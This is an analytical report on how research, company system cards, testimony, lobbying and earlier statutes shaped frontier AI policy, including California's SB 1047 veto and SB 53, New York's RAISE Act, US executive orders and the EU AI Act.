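# Which Sources of Evidence Shape Frontier AI Laws and Executive Policy

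## What counts as evidence in frontier AI policy, and how can its influence be traced?

Frontier AI policy is the set of laws, executive orders and government testing programmes that deal with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Laws usually identify these models by a compute threshold, the number of training operations above which a rule applies, commonly 10^26. Few of the people who write these rules have built or tested a frontier model, so they rely on others, including the companies the rules would bind, for information about what the models can do, what has already gone wrong and what may come next.

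The main policies in the United States, with the European Union and the United Kingdom for comparison, are these:

- two state laws of 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act;
- Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025;
- two of Trump's own orders, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the second of which is Executive Order 14409;
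- drafts in Congress, among them a House text by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the subject of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a Senate text with a duty of care for AI firms, which Stan (2026) described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*;
- the EU's AI Act of 2024;
- the mandates of safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

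The drafts are among many proposals for AI legislation, and members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, as Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Congress had also enacted more AI legislation than people commonly suppose, though mostly about military use. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* counted 147 AI-related laws and provisions enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, 111 of them in the annual acts that authorise defence spending.

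Governments record more of their reasoning for some kinds of policy than for others. An American bill may open with findings, which state the facts and reasons the legislature relies on. Before a vote, legislative staff may write a committee analysis for members, which often cites sources that the bill omits. An executive order is a directive from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, so it has no committee analysis, and its opening statement of purpose need not cite any sources. When an agency asks for views on a proposed rule or question, the written replies are called public comments.

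### The kinds of evidence

Besides research, lawmakers draw on testimony, capability demonstrations, evaluations and incidents. Testimony is what a witness tells a committee, aloud or in writing, and in AI the witness is often an executive of a company that builds the models. A capability demonstration shows that a model can do something significant or dangerous, such as finding unknown flaws in widely used software. The developer usually gives the demonstration and chooses what to show and when. An evaluation is a structured test of a model's abilities or behaviour. Its advantage over a demonstration is that a tester can repeat it on the next model and compare the results. Incidents are harms or near misses that have already happened. They are hard to dismiss, but a single incident establishes only that something can happen and doesn't show how often it will.

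Research papers on AI often appear first as preprints, before peer review. Think tanks turn research into reports for officials, sometimes with suggested wording for a rule. Surveys collect the opinions of experts or the public, while forecasts put dates or probabilities on future events. Drafters also take definitions, thresholds and penalties from earlier laws. An earlier law is weak evidence about AI itself but fairly good evidence that a legislature will accept a given clause.

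These categories overlap. A developer's test result can pass from a preprint to a think-tank report to a senator's question at a hearing. By then, that one test may look like several independent sources.

### What it means to use research

The American sociologist Carol Weiss spent years studying how the US government dealt with social research. *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979) describes seven senses in which officials might be said to "use" it. Three are especially helpful for reading a policy's record. Officials may use research to solve a problem, to understand the problem differently, or to justify a choice they have already made. Later writers, including Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001) in *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, call these instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use.

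In the problem-solving case, research supplies information that a pending decision lacks. Executive Order 14409, for example, directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and use it to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Weiss thought this kind of use was rare because it requires a well-defined decision, officials with the authority to make it, and a question that depends at least partly on information. The findings must also be clear, arrive before the officials decide, and not conflict with strong political interests. As a rough indication of scale, the National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) reports that programmes the US government funded on clear evidence of effectiveness made up less than 0.2% of non-military discretionary spending in fiscal 2011.

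Weiss believed that research more often works slowly, as its concepts spread among officials and the public until they shape how people see an issue. Research on scaling laws is a likely example in frontier AI. It found that models improve predictably with more training compute, which made compute an obvious way for lawmakers to define the models they were worried about. This influence did not require any one paper to persuade a legislator. Weiss called this process enlightenment, but did not assume it was benign. Oversimplified and mistaken generalisations spread the same way, and striking results may spread further than sound ones.

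In justification, decision-makers have already taken a position, for reasons of interest or ideology, and use research to support it. The opening of Executive Order 14409 credits the administration's removal of regulatory constraints with growth and investment in AI. This claim supports an existing policy but gives no source, so strictly it is justification by assertion, with no study to examine. Scientists often complain about research being used to justify positions already taken. The National Research Council partly defends the practice on the grounds that once one side argues from evidence, its opponents find it harder to ignore that evidence or leave it unchallenged, and over time more of the argument is about research.

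All such typologies are hard to apply because a reader cannot see how the evidence was used. The same evaluation might settle a technical question for an agency, change how a senator thinks about cyberattacks, and help a governor justify a bill the governor already wanted to sign, yet the footnote citing it could be identical in each case. The National Research Council adds that officials themselves probably cannot distinguish sharply between these uses when they explain how they used a piece of knowledge.

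### A ladder of proof

Claims about influence therefore need grading by the strength of what supports them. Landry and colleagues worked with a six-stage scale for academic research: transmission, cognition, reference, effort, influence and application. They applied it to 1,129 Canadian social scientists, and found that the main barrier lay at the very bottom, between researchers who never sent their results to practitioners and those who did. Their scale relies on researchers' own accounts of where their work went. Someone who begins with a finished law and looks backwards needs somewhat different rungs:

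1. The evidence was available.
2. The policy's authors cited it.
3. The text of the policy matches it.
4. The dates fit.
5. Participants say that it mattered.
6. The decision would have differed without it.

Evidence can influence a policy decision only if officials have access to it before they decide. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) calls this kind of check a hoop test. A hypothesis that fails is eliminated, but one that passes gains only a little support. The publication date does not always show when officials learned of a result, because companies and researchers can share findings privately months earlier.

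A citation shows that someone involved in the drafting knew of a source and thought it worth citing, but not that they read it or that it changed anyone's mind. A source may also influence a text that does not cite it. *From Evidence to Impact*, a study of clinical guidelines for diabetes, looked for "hidden citations", where the text credits research without a formal reference, and "token citations", where the text includes a formal reference but gives the research no credit. Both were pervasive. Medical guidelines are referenced much more strictly than statutes, so the problem is probably worse in legislation.

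If a law contains what a report recommended, the report's backers got what they wanted, but they did not necessarily cause it. Political scientists call this measure preference attainment. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) points out that public opinion may have favoured the same outcome anyway. The measure can also understate influence, since a group that seems to have lost may have prevented something worse. In frontier AI law, a 'match' may also come from a shared source. A think-tank paper that proposed a threshold of 10^26 operations would match SB 53, but both could have taken the number from the 2023 executive order. Unusual wording is better evidence than a shared idea or a round number, because two drafters are unlikely to arrive at it separately.

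Dates are most useful when successive drafts survive. If a clause first appears in the draft after a hearing, the hearing may have prompted it, but so may anything else that happened between the two drafts. A lack of lobbying can also mislead. Dür imagines a European directive that passes with hardly any lobbying because interest groups had shaped the proposal before the Commission adopted it and had nothing left to ask for. An observer might wrongly conclude that the groups were powerless.

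Participants know things that no document contains, but they have reasons to slant their accounts. Lobbyists may exaggerate their influence to impress their members, or play it down to avoid provoking a counter-campaign. Officials tend to insist that nobody influenced them. On European trade policy, according to Dür, non-governmental organisations complained that business had all the influence, while business lobbyists complained about the power of the non-governmental organisations. Participants also tend to remember events as more orderly than they were. Their testimony deserves more weight when it dates from the time of the decision or goes against their own interests.

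The top rung is a claim about a world that did not occur, so it has to be supported by ruling out other explanations. Collier calls a clue that would nearly settle the matter a smoking gun. An example is a dated memo in which an official rewrites a clause and gives a particular test result as the reason. Finding such a memo strongly confirms the hypothesis, but failing to find one weakens it only somewhat, because most officials don't write them. Evidence that confirmed one explanation and eliminated all its rivals would be stronger still, but BetterEvaluation, an online guide to evaluation methods, notes that such evidence is rarely available in practice. In a 2019 addendum, Collier also accepted that rival explanations need not exclude one another. A company's demonstration and its lobbying campaign might both have been necessary for a decision, in which case it makes little sense to ask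 which one was the cause.

### What private and classified material does to the record

Evidence can decide a policy question without leaving a public trace. A classified briefing, for example, might leave no citation, no matching public text and no participant who is free to talk. Executive Order 14409 cites no study, test or incident, and the benchmarking it sets up is classified. Tests under commercial agreements can be almost as hidden from the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that earlier agreements gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

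Dür warns that in such conditions researchers may mistake a lack of evidence for proof that there was no influence. If the lobbying happened in private, a strict investigator will be unable to document one step in the causal chain and will conclude that there was no influence. Sometimes officials soften a proposal in advance because they expect a powerful industry to object, so there is no conversation to discover.

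Phone calls and secure briefings mostly leave no public trace, unlike papers, reports and public comments, so a count of visible sources will tend to overstate the influence of academics and think tanks and understate that of companies and intelligence agencies. This does not mean the hidden material was decisive, since a briefing with no public record may equally well have changed nothing.

### How often policy documents cite research

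Of the ways to trace evidence's influence on policy, researchers have measured citation on the largest scale. *Science cited in policy documents* (Fang, Dudek and colleagues, 2024) matched 18,343,140 papers published between 2010 and 2019 with the reference lists in Overton, a database of policy documents. About 3.9% of the papers had at least one policy citation. The share was 12.34% in the social sciences and humanities and 0.93% in mathematics and computer science.

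*Overton* (Szomszor and Adie, 2022) uses "policy document" broadly, to include reports, white papers, clinical guidelines, parliamentary transcripts and legal documents, published by think tanks and charities as well as governments. A mention in a think-tank pamphlet therefore counts as much as one in a statute.

These figures are dated because the match used Overton as it stood in June 2020, before any of the frontier AI laws existed. Recent papers had also had little time to be cited, so only 0.78% of those from 2019 had a policy citation, compared with 6.47% of those from 2010. The sample included only papers that had a digital identifier and were indexed in Web of Science, which leaves out a great many preprints. The share cited was especially low for conference papers, a main outlet for AI research, at about 0.4% (5,238 of some 1.2 million). The baseline shows that policy citations are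 scarce, but it cannot be used to judge how many citations an AI bill should contain, since most papers in mathematics and computer science have no bearing on any law.

*Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that 7.7% of the about 17.5 million policy documents in a June 2025 snapshot of Overton cited research. The share was 31.0% for think tanks, 20.9% for intergovernmental organisations and 4.7% for governments, and documents on legal topics had the lowest share of any topic cluster. Murat and colleagues suggest that governments may use less research or may consult it without citing it, and that Overton's software misses some references, especially in non-Western languages. It is therefore normal for a statute to have no academic references, and their absence is weak evidence that its drafters read no research.

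*How does scientific research influence policymaking?* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces how citations connect research to AI policy. It covers nearly 10,000 AI policy documents and more than 1.6 million links between them and research articles. A link is direct if the policy document cites the article itself, and indirect if it cites another policy document that had cited the article. The study also distinguishes links by whether one or several citation paths connect the same document and article. It treats multiple paths, which it calls reinforcement, as a sign of stronger influence. Together, the two distinctions give four types of pathway.

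In a summary of the work, Cao and colleagues report that 6.22% of pathways were direct (3.41% and 2.81% for the two types) and 93.78% were indirect (44.95% and 48.83%). The method itself produces some of this imbalance, because a government paper that cites one long report gains an indirect link to every article in the report's bibliography, even if nobody in the government knows of those articles. The 94% therefore reflects how heavily policy documents cite one another at least as much as how widely any given finding spread.

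Intergovernmental organisations were key intermediaries between research and policy. Their documents and those of EU institutions tended to cite research indirectly and by several paths, whereas national governments such as those of Spain and Singapore were more likely to cite articles directly. Articles from the United States supported policymaking both at home and abroad, while those from EU countries mainly supported the EU and intergovernmental bodies. The documents cover all kinds of AI policy, including education and the environment, so the proportions may not hold for frontier models. Even so, when a government learns of research through another body's report, that body has already chosen which findings the government will see.

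## What reasons do the laws and their authors give?

California has an unusually full record of why it regulated frontier models. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed with a written explanation. Newsom then asked a group of academics for a report, and in 2025 he signed a lighter bill, SB 53. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote both bills, so a change of author cannot explain their differences.

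### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut a model down promptly, and assess its risks, and outside auditors would have checked their work. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. This summary comes from the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for a hearing the following year.

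The bill's findings gave two main reasons for acting. AI could bring wide benefits to California, but without proper human control it could help people create biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or mount cyberattacks. The second reason is a threat model, an account of who or what could cause which harm. The findings cited no study, test or incident to support it.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, after companies had sent letters about it. In his veto message, he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it didn't account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

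He did not explain what such an analysis would contain. He probably meant evidence of how fast models are gaining dangerous abilities, and which models those are. His two examples of work rooted in science were guidance on national security risks from the US AI Safety Institute and his own agencies' analyses of threats to critical infrastructure, and both were still in progress. His veto message cited no study for its point about smaller models, so, like the bill, it did not meet the standard he set.

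### How the California Report defines evidence

Newsom asked three people to lead the new report: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. The outside reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had supported the bill. The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 submissions on it, and released the final version that June.

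In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) define evidence broadly, as "systematic analysis that pays careful attention to emerging scientific knowledge" and to the wider context. They note that evidence-based policy in medicine has often prioritised randomised trials, but they consider the science of testing AI too immature for that. They therefore also count historical comparisons, simulations, adversarial testing (in which testers try to make a system misbehave) and reasoning from theory. They argue that people can predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without seeing one explode.

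That example makes the case for AI look stronger than it is, because physicists had a well-tested theory of fission and nobody has a comparable theory of what harm the next model will do. Still, the definition of evidence mattered, because if the group had accepted only observed harm, it could have recommended almost nothing about biological weapons or loss of control.

They rely on the International AI Safety Report for the state of the science. The report, led by Bengio with contributions from 96 experts, separates harms with established evidence, such as scams, bias and privacy violations, from those where the evidence is growing but unclear, such as AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Their evidence on company practice comes from the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 developers on what they disclose, with average scores of 31% for risk mitigation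 and 15% for the effects of models after release. Their lessons about regulation come from history, including that of tobacco and oil companies that kept damaging research to themselves.

The group relied heavily on system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and safeguards, for evidence of what had changed since the veto. OpenAI had rated its model's risk as "medium" for weapons, cybersecurity and model autonomy. Anthropic had added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. The group added several paragraphs of new evidence on risk between the March draft and the final version.

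The newest evidence of danger came largely from the companies the state was considering regulating. A company's warning about its own product is more believable than its reassurance, although a warning can also advertise how capable the product is. Bommasani and colleagues were aware of this problem, and much of their advice is about letting outsiders check what companies report. They also advise policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines.

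Some of the report's sources also had close ties to its authors. Its section on incident reporting builds on a recommendation from a federal advisory committee, and a footnote discloses that some of the same people wrote both. The two documents are therefore not independent support for the recommendation, though this doesn't make it wrong.

### What legislative staff gave to members

The Assembly committee's background paper, written for a hearing on 27 May 2025, drew on a similar mix of evidence. It covers both frontier models and automated decision systems, which score or rank people for purposes such as hiring, housing and bail. For the decision systems, staff could cite documented harms, some of them reported in peer-reviewed studies. One study, published in *Science* in 2019, showed that a health-care algorithm gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients.

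For frontier models, they relied more on preprints, company posts, press reports and the International AI Safety Report. They called the risks "speculative and remote" for the moment. Their evidence on biological weapons was a preprint about a classroom exercise at MIT, in which students using chatbots took less than an hour to identify four potential pandemic pathogens and get advice on how to make them. The exercise had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it could not measure how much risk the chatbots added.

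Staff quoted the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic on when human-level AI might arrive and cited *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters. They also cited a newspaper article arguing that human-level AI was unlikely to come soon. Members who read the paper would have seen that experts disagreed, but would have had little help judging which side had the better evidence.

### Which recommendations reached SB 53

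A much smaller version of SB 53 was already before the legislature when the final report came out. In July 2025 Wiener expanded the bill and presented the new version as based on the working group's recommendations. In the bill's findings, the legislature names the group and cites its report and testimony from legislative hearings. Several findings repeat the report's principles almost word for word.

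The borrowing was selective, as a comparison with both of Wiener's bills shows.

| Recommendation in the California Report | SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | SB 53 (2025, law) |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose safety and security practices | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes, including contractors | Yes, for employees who work on critical safety risks |
| Report incidents to government | Yes, within 72 hours | Yes, within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life |
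| Have third parties evaluate models | Yes, through audits | No, developers disclose only whether they used one |
| Protect outside researchers who test models | No | No |
| Disclose how developers obtain data and where people use models | No | No |
| Avoid relying on compute alone to decide who is covered | Compute plus training cost | Compute plus company revenue, for the main duties |

The first version of SB 53 did not require third-party evaluation, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules. Legislators added a requirement in July 2025, the month after the report by Bommasani and colleagues recommended such evaluations, and removed it before the final vote. That report lists whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key instruments of transparency, but the matching sentence in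 SB 53's findings leaves out third-party evaluations.

The legislature also departed from the report on which companies to cover. Bommasani and colleagues considered general measures of company size "generally undesirable", because small firms such as the Chinese company DeepSeek can build influential and risky models. Yet the main duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Legislators also dropped a provision in an earlier draft that would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers came to pose a catastrophic risk.

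Newsom signed a law with the same weakness he had cited as a reason for vetoing SB 1047. The gap may have mattered less to him when the duties were lighter. Either way, the danger from smaller models seems unlikely to have decided the veto.

The evidence that the working group's report influenced the bill is unusually strong, because the legislature cited it, the text matches, the dates fit and the bill's author said that it mattered. How much the report changed is less clear. Whistleblower protection, incident reporting and published safety protocols were all in SB 1047 before the working group existed. They were also close to what companies already did or were willing to accept. CSIS observes that the strictest state bills failed, while those that mirrored industry practice became law.

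The report probably did more to justify these measures than to introduce them. It gave Newsom the expert backing he had asked for and Wiener a source that the governor could not easily dismiss. The documents don't show whether Newsom would have signed the same light-touch bill without it.

### Which sources the texts name

The European Union gives its reasons for a law in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the binding articles. The AI Act's recitals on general-purpose models, the EU's term for the broader class that includes frontier models, refer to risks that "international approaches" have identified, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They do not name these approaches. They justify the compute threshold by referring to the state of the art.

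The Act left most of the detail to a Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can sign to show how they will comply. Independent experts led the drafting, with Bengio chairing the group on technical risk mitigation. Much of the technical evidence in the EU therefore came in after legislators had voted.

The table compares the sources that each text names, in rough order of date.

| Text | Sources it names | What it does not cite |
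|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, recitals on general-purpose models (2024) | Unnamed international approaches | Any particular study or model test |
| SB 1047, findings (2024) | None | Any study, test or incident |
| Newsom's veto message (2024) | Federal guidance and state risk analyses, both unfinished | Any completed study or test |
| Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, hearing paper (2025) | International AI Safety Report, preprints, company documents, press | Results of government model tests |
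| Bommasani and colleagues, California Report (2025) | International AI Safety Report, system cards, academic research, historical cases | Results of government model tests, in its update on risks since the veto |
| SB 53, findings (2025) | The California Report and hearing testimony | Any individual study, test or incident |
| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | None | Any study, test or incident |

Papers written for decision-makers cite detailed sources, but most of those sources are missing from the texts that have legal force. SB 53 cites one report, and a reader has to open that report to find the system cards it draws on. The evidence reached the law through a single expert group, which is the indirect route from research to policy that Cao and colleagues measured.

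### Copying between laws

The influence of earlier laws is easier to trace than that of any of these sources, because later laws can copy their numbers and clauses. New York offers the best test, since one version of its RAISE Act was written before California's SB 53 and another after it. The legislature passed the act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December with amendments to follow.

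The earlier version of New York's law defined covered models by compute and a training cost of at least $100 million. The final version replaced the cost test with California's revenue test of $500 million. It also lowered the number of deaths that count as a catastrophe from 100 to 50, as California had done, and added loss of control to its list of risks. It adopted California's approach to outside audits, in which developers disclose whether they used one.

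The shared threshold of 10^26 operations is weak evidence that New York copied California, since the 2023 executive order had already used it. The shared figures of 50 deaths and $500 million in revenue are much stronger evidence, because there is no scientific reason to choose exactly those numbers and New York had chosen different ones before California's law existed.

New York did not copy everything, however. It kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which SB 1047 had also used, and added a 24-hour deadline for imminent threats to life. The 72-hour period may not come from SB 1047, since data breach rules sometimes use it too. The final text also lacks the whistleblower protections that California adopted and the first version of RAISE included.

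Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026. It shares California's figure of 50 deaths and its reporting deadlines of 15 days and 24 hours. But Illinois legislators required third-party evaluation, which California and New York had both considered and dropped. No later state bill in the CSIS comparison revived the shutdown requirement from SB 1047, so legislators seem to have learned from that bill's veto as well as from the laws that passed.

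The EU's rules differ more. The strictest duties start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and regulators can also apply them to smaller models. The Code of Practice covers risks to fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation, which the American laws leave out. It also requires third-party evaluation, unless a similar model has already proved safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

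CSIS explains the similarities as "coevolution", in which the same companies, researchers and campaign groups took part in several processes at once. Rishi Bommasani, for example, was a lead writer of the California Report and vice-chair of the transparency group for the EU code. If CSIS is right, two laws may resemble each other because the same person advised on both, even if neither drafter copied the other. This explanation works well for broad ideas such as published safety protocols, but less well for New York's late switch to California's exact numbers.

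Congress can also draw on the state laws. The pending House texts, H.R. 9925 (the FRONTIER Act) and the Obernolte–Trahan draft, came after the California and New York laws. According to CSIS, the core elements of the state bills are inspiring a possible federal law. State laws also give federal legislators a reason to act, as the Obernolte–Trahan draft would preempt them for three years.

Legislators can also copy from groups outside government. In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025), working for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, looked for such copying in 1,804 state and federal bills from January 2023 to mid-April 2025 on AI and automated decisions. They compared these with three model bills, which are templates for legislators to adapt. One reportedly came from the software company Workday, one from the Lawyers'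 Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and one from the American Legislative Exchange Council, an association that promotes model state laws.

They split every text into sentences and scored how closely each sentence in a template matched one in a bill. A bill counted as highly similar if at least ten sentences, each of ten words or more, scored 80% or higher. Only 25 matches, equal to about 1.4% of the bills, met this threshold: 12 with the civil rights template, nine with Workday's and four with the Council's. One federal bill, the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, followed the civil rights template almost sentence by sentence but left out its section on data security.

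The low figure does not show that copying is rare among frontier AI laws. None of the three templates is about frontier models, and the sample ends before New York and California passed their laws. Pham and colleagues also used only the latest version of each bill, so they could not tell which clauses were added by amendment. A legislature can also copy a single provision, such as a $500 million threshold, without copying ten sentences.

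Earlier laws are therefore the easiest source to trace in this record, at least for definitions, numbers and deadlines, but they aren't necessarily the most influential. The match shows where New York got its revenue test, but not why its leaders followed California. They may have wanted to spare companies from two sets of rules, or companies may have pressed them to match California's.

### What legislators say moved them

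Surveys and interviews can fill part of this gap. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. They asked respondents to rank seven groups by how important it was to listen to each one on AI policy.

Republicans ranked private companies one standard deviation higher than Democrats did. The parties agreed more on academics and think tanks, which both ranked, on average, second on ethical and social questions and third on security and economic competitiveness. The exact ranks deserve little weight because so few legislators responded. Legislators who answer a survey about AI may also be more interested in research than their colleagues, and all of them answered before ChatGPT and the frontier bills.

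Jacobson and colleagues also studied four cases of AI legislation, which show how evidence and politics interacted. In Colorado in 2021, insurers and business groups opposed consumer and civil rights groups over a bill on insurance pricing. No academics testified, and the bill passed on party lines. The following year, six academics testified for restrictions on facial recognition, and that bill won some Republican votes. Their testimony may have helped, but the bill's subject may have helped too, because it dealt mainly with public agencies and drew only two opposing witnesses.

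In Idaho, supporters of a 2019 bill on algorithms that assess defendants before trial first argued that the tools could be racially biased. Opponents disputed this, so the sponsor argued instead that the public should be able to see how the tools worked. Legislators removed the requirement to show that a tool was free of bias, kept the requirement for public access, and passed the bill unanimously.

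California similarly moved from duties to prevent harm in SB 1047 to duties to disclose in SB 53. Jacobson and colleagues found that disclosure is often the "lowest common denominator" on which the parties can agree. This is a serious alternative to the explanation that the California Report's evidence led legislators to transparency, since they might have chosen it anyway as the measure that the fewest people opposed.

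Members of Congress and their staff describe a process in which research plays an even smaller part. *Governance at a Crossroads*, a Harvard working paper by Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues (2025), combined interviews in Congress and industry with an analysis of 150 AI bills from the 2023–24 Congress. Only 17 of the bills got out of committee, and none became law.

A Senate policy adviser said that industry's support or opposition was "crucial, maybe the most important honestly". Another staff member said that Congress was most comfortable reacting to "a rupture or big problem" and struggled to look ahead. Several described a lack of urgency, and some were waiting to see how regulation worked out in Europe. Staff had access to expertise, including briefings from the administration, industry and Congress's own research services, but nobody quoted in the paper's account of Congress credits a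 particular study or test with changing a vote.

These interviews deserve some weight because staff gain little by admitting that companies have so much power over their work. They are not proof, though, and Carvão and colleagues report themes with anonymous quotations without counting how many people held each view. Paulo Carvão is also a former IBM executive, and the paper argues for a partnership between government and industry. Staff thought that inaction suited technology companies, but the industry interviewees did not share that view.

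## Who supplies testimony and public comments, and what evidence do they bring?

Hearings and public comments leave a record anyone can read, unlike the mostly private conversations that congressional staff described to Carvão and colleagues. Witness lists show whom legislators wanted to hear, because committees choose who testifies. Federal agencies accept comments from anyone, so the commenters are those who had the time and motive to write.

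### Testimony to the Senate

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one people testified for about 15 hours in total. The first three hearings were about regulating AI in general, and the other three covered journalism, election deepfakes and the views of company insiders.

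Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then read the transcripts for recurring ideas, coding about three lines at a time. The paper quotes examples of each idea but doesn't count how often it came up or how often witnesses disputed it. Leach was also looking for assumptions about progress and the public interest that favoured industry, so was likely to find some. The results show that senators heard these ideas and repeated some of them, but not that the ideas dominated the 15 hours of testimony.

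The paper describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and at one point counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants. Its own appendix lists 21 names, and the industry's share depends on who counts:

- Leach labels eight witnesses only as technology industry, which is 38% of the total.
- Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, whom Leach labels as both academic and industry, bring the number to ten.
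- Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who used to work at Google, makes eleven.
- Helen Toner and William Saunders, whom Leach labels as formerly industry, make thirteen, or 62%.

The higher figures include some of the industry's critics, such as Bengio, who had signed an open letter asking companies to pause the training of more powerful models. At the three general hearings, five of the nine witnesses were company executives and the other four were professors. No technology company testified at the hearing on journalism, where three of the four witnesses represented media companies or their trade associations. No trade union or consumer group appears on the list.

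Leach found that industry witnesses and senators shared three assumptions: AI will bring tremendous benefits, its development is inevitable, and the success of American AI companies serves American values. Leach calls the third "AI nationalism".

The best example of a senator dropping a company's caveats concerns AI's benefits. At the first hearing, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said the company hoped to build tools that could help with climate change and curing cancer, but that its current systems could not yet do so. At the second, Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, presented curing cancer as a current use of AI, giving it as an example when he said that there "are enormously productive uses."

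Leach argues that senators often lost the caveats in this way, but the other main example is weaker because Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, called AI's potential "enormous" but said only that drug companies "could" use it to find new treatments. Some of the boldest claims also came from people outside industry. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told senators that human-level AI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Leach calculates that this is 222 times the value of the US stock market and notes that Russell did not explain the estimate at the hearing.

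In discussing inevitability, Leach quotes William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company NVIDIA, who said that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor, but he cannot have picked it up from Dally's testimony, because Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. It is a stock phrase that both men probably already knew.

Blumenthal also said that a pause in AI development was not going to happen, and compared the situation to a gold rush. Leach takes this as a sign that belief in AI's inevitability had ruled out strong regulation. But Blumenthal still wanted strict rules: in September 2023 he and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, proposed requiring developers of advanced models to get a licence.

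The examples of AI nationalism are harder to interpret. Rijul Gupta, who ran a company called DeepMedia, warned senators against copying China's state-driven approach. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for rules on particular uses of AI rather than on the technology itself. Senator Chris Coons worried that China was building AI to reinforce its political system, and wanted American AI to strengthen democracy and open markets. Companies gain from this argument, but many senators were worried about China long before they took an interest in AI, so a transcript can't show how much of their position came from companies and how much from those earlier worries.

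Leach concludes that the shared assumptions took the place of evidence and drew attention away from present harms, such as discrimination and energy use. The passages Leach quotes support part of this, since they contain several forecasts and almost nothing about how anyone arrived at them. That was a good reason for senators to ask more questions, but not to assume the forecasts were wrong, because forecasts about a new technology can turn out to be right even when the person making them has little evidence.

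Executives remained prominent after this series ended. In May 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on how the United States could stay ahead in AI, and all four witnesses were technology executives: Altman, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. The next month a House committee on competition with China heard from a more varied panel: Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Thomas Mahnken of a defence think tank; and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group.

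### When influence becomes capture

People who worry about who testifies are usually worried about regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons why AI is prone to capture. The technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Officials who know they lack expertise go to the people who have it, and in AI those people often work for the companies the rules would affect.

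*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central government regulator, points out that AI threatens the incomes of many established groups, including lawyers, media companies, universities and health-care providers. Like the AI industry, these groups could try to turn a regulator to their advantage. The Senate's hearing on journalism is a better example of this concern than of influence by technology companies. The *Framework* also notes that regulatory capture need not involve corruption. An official can act honestly and still see a problem mainly as the industry does.

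Influence is easier to demonstrate than capture, because demonstrating capture requires showing both that the industry changed the outcome and that the public was worse off for it. A company may persuade a legislator to fix a badly drafted clause, for example, and the public may benefit.

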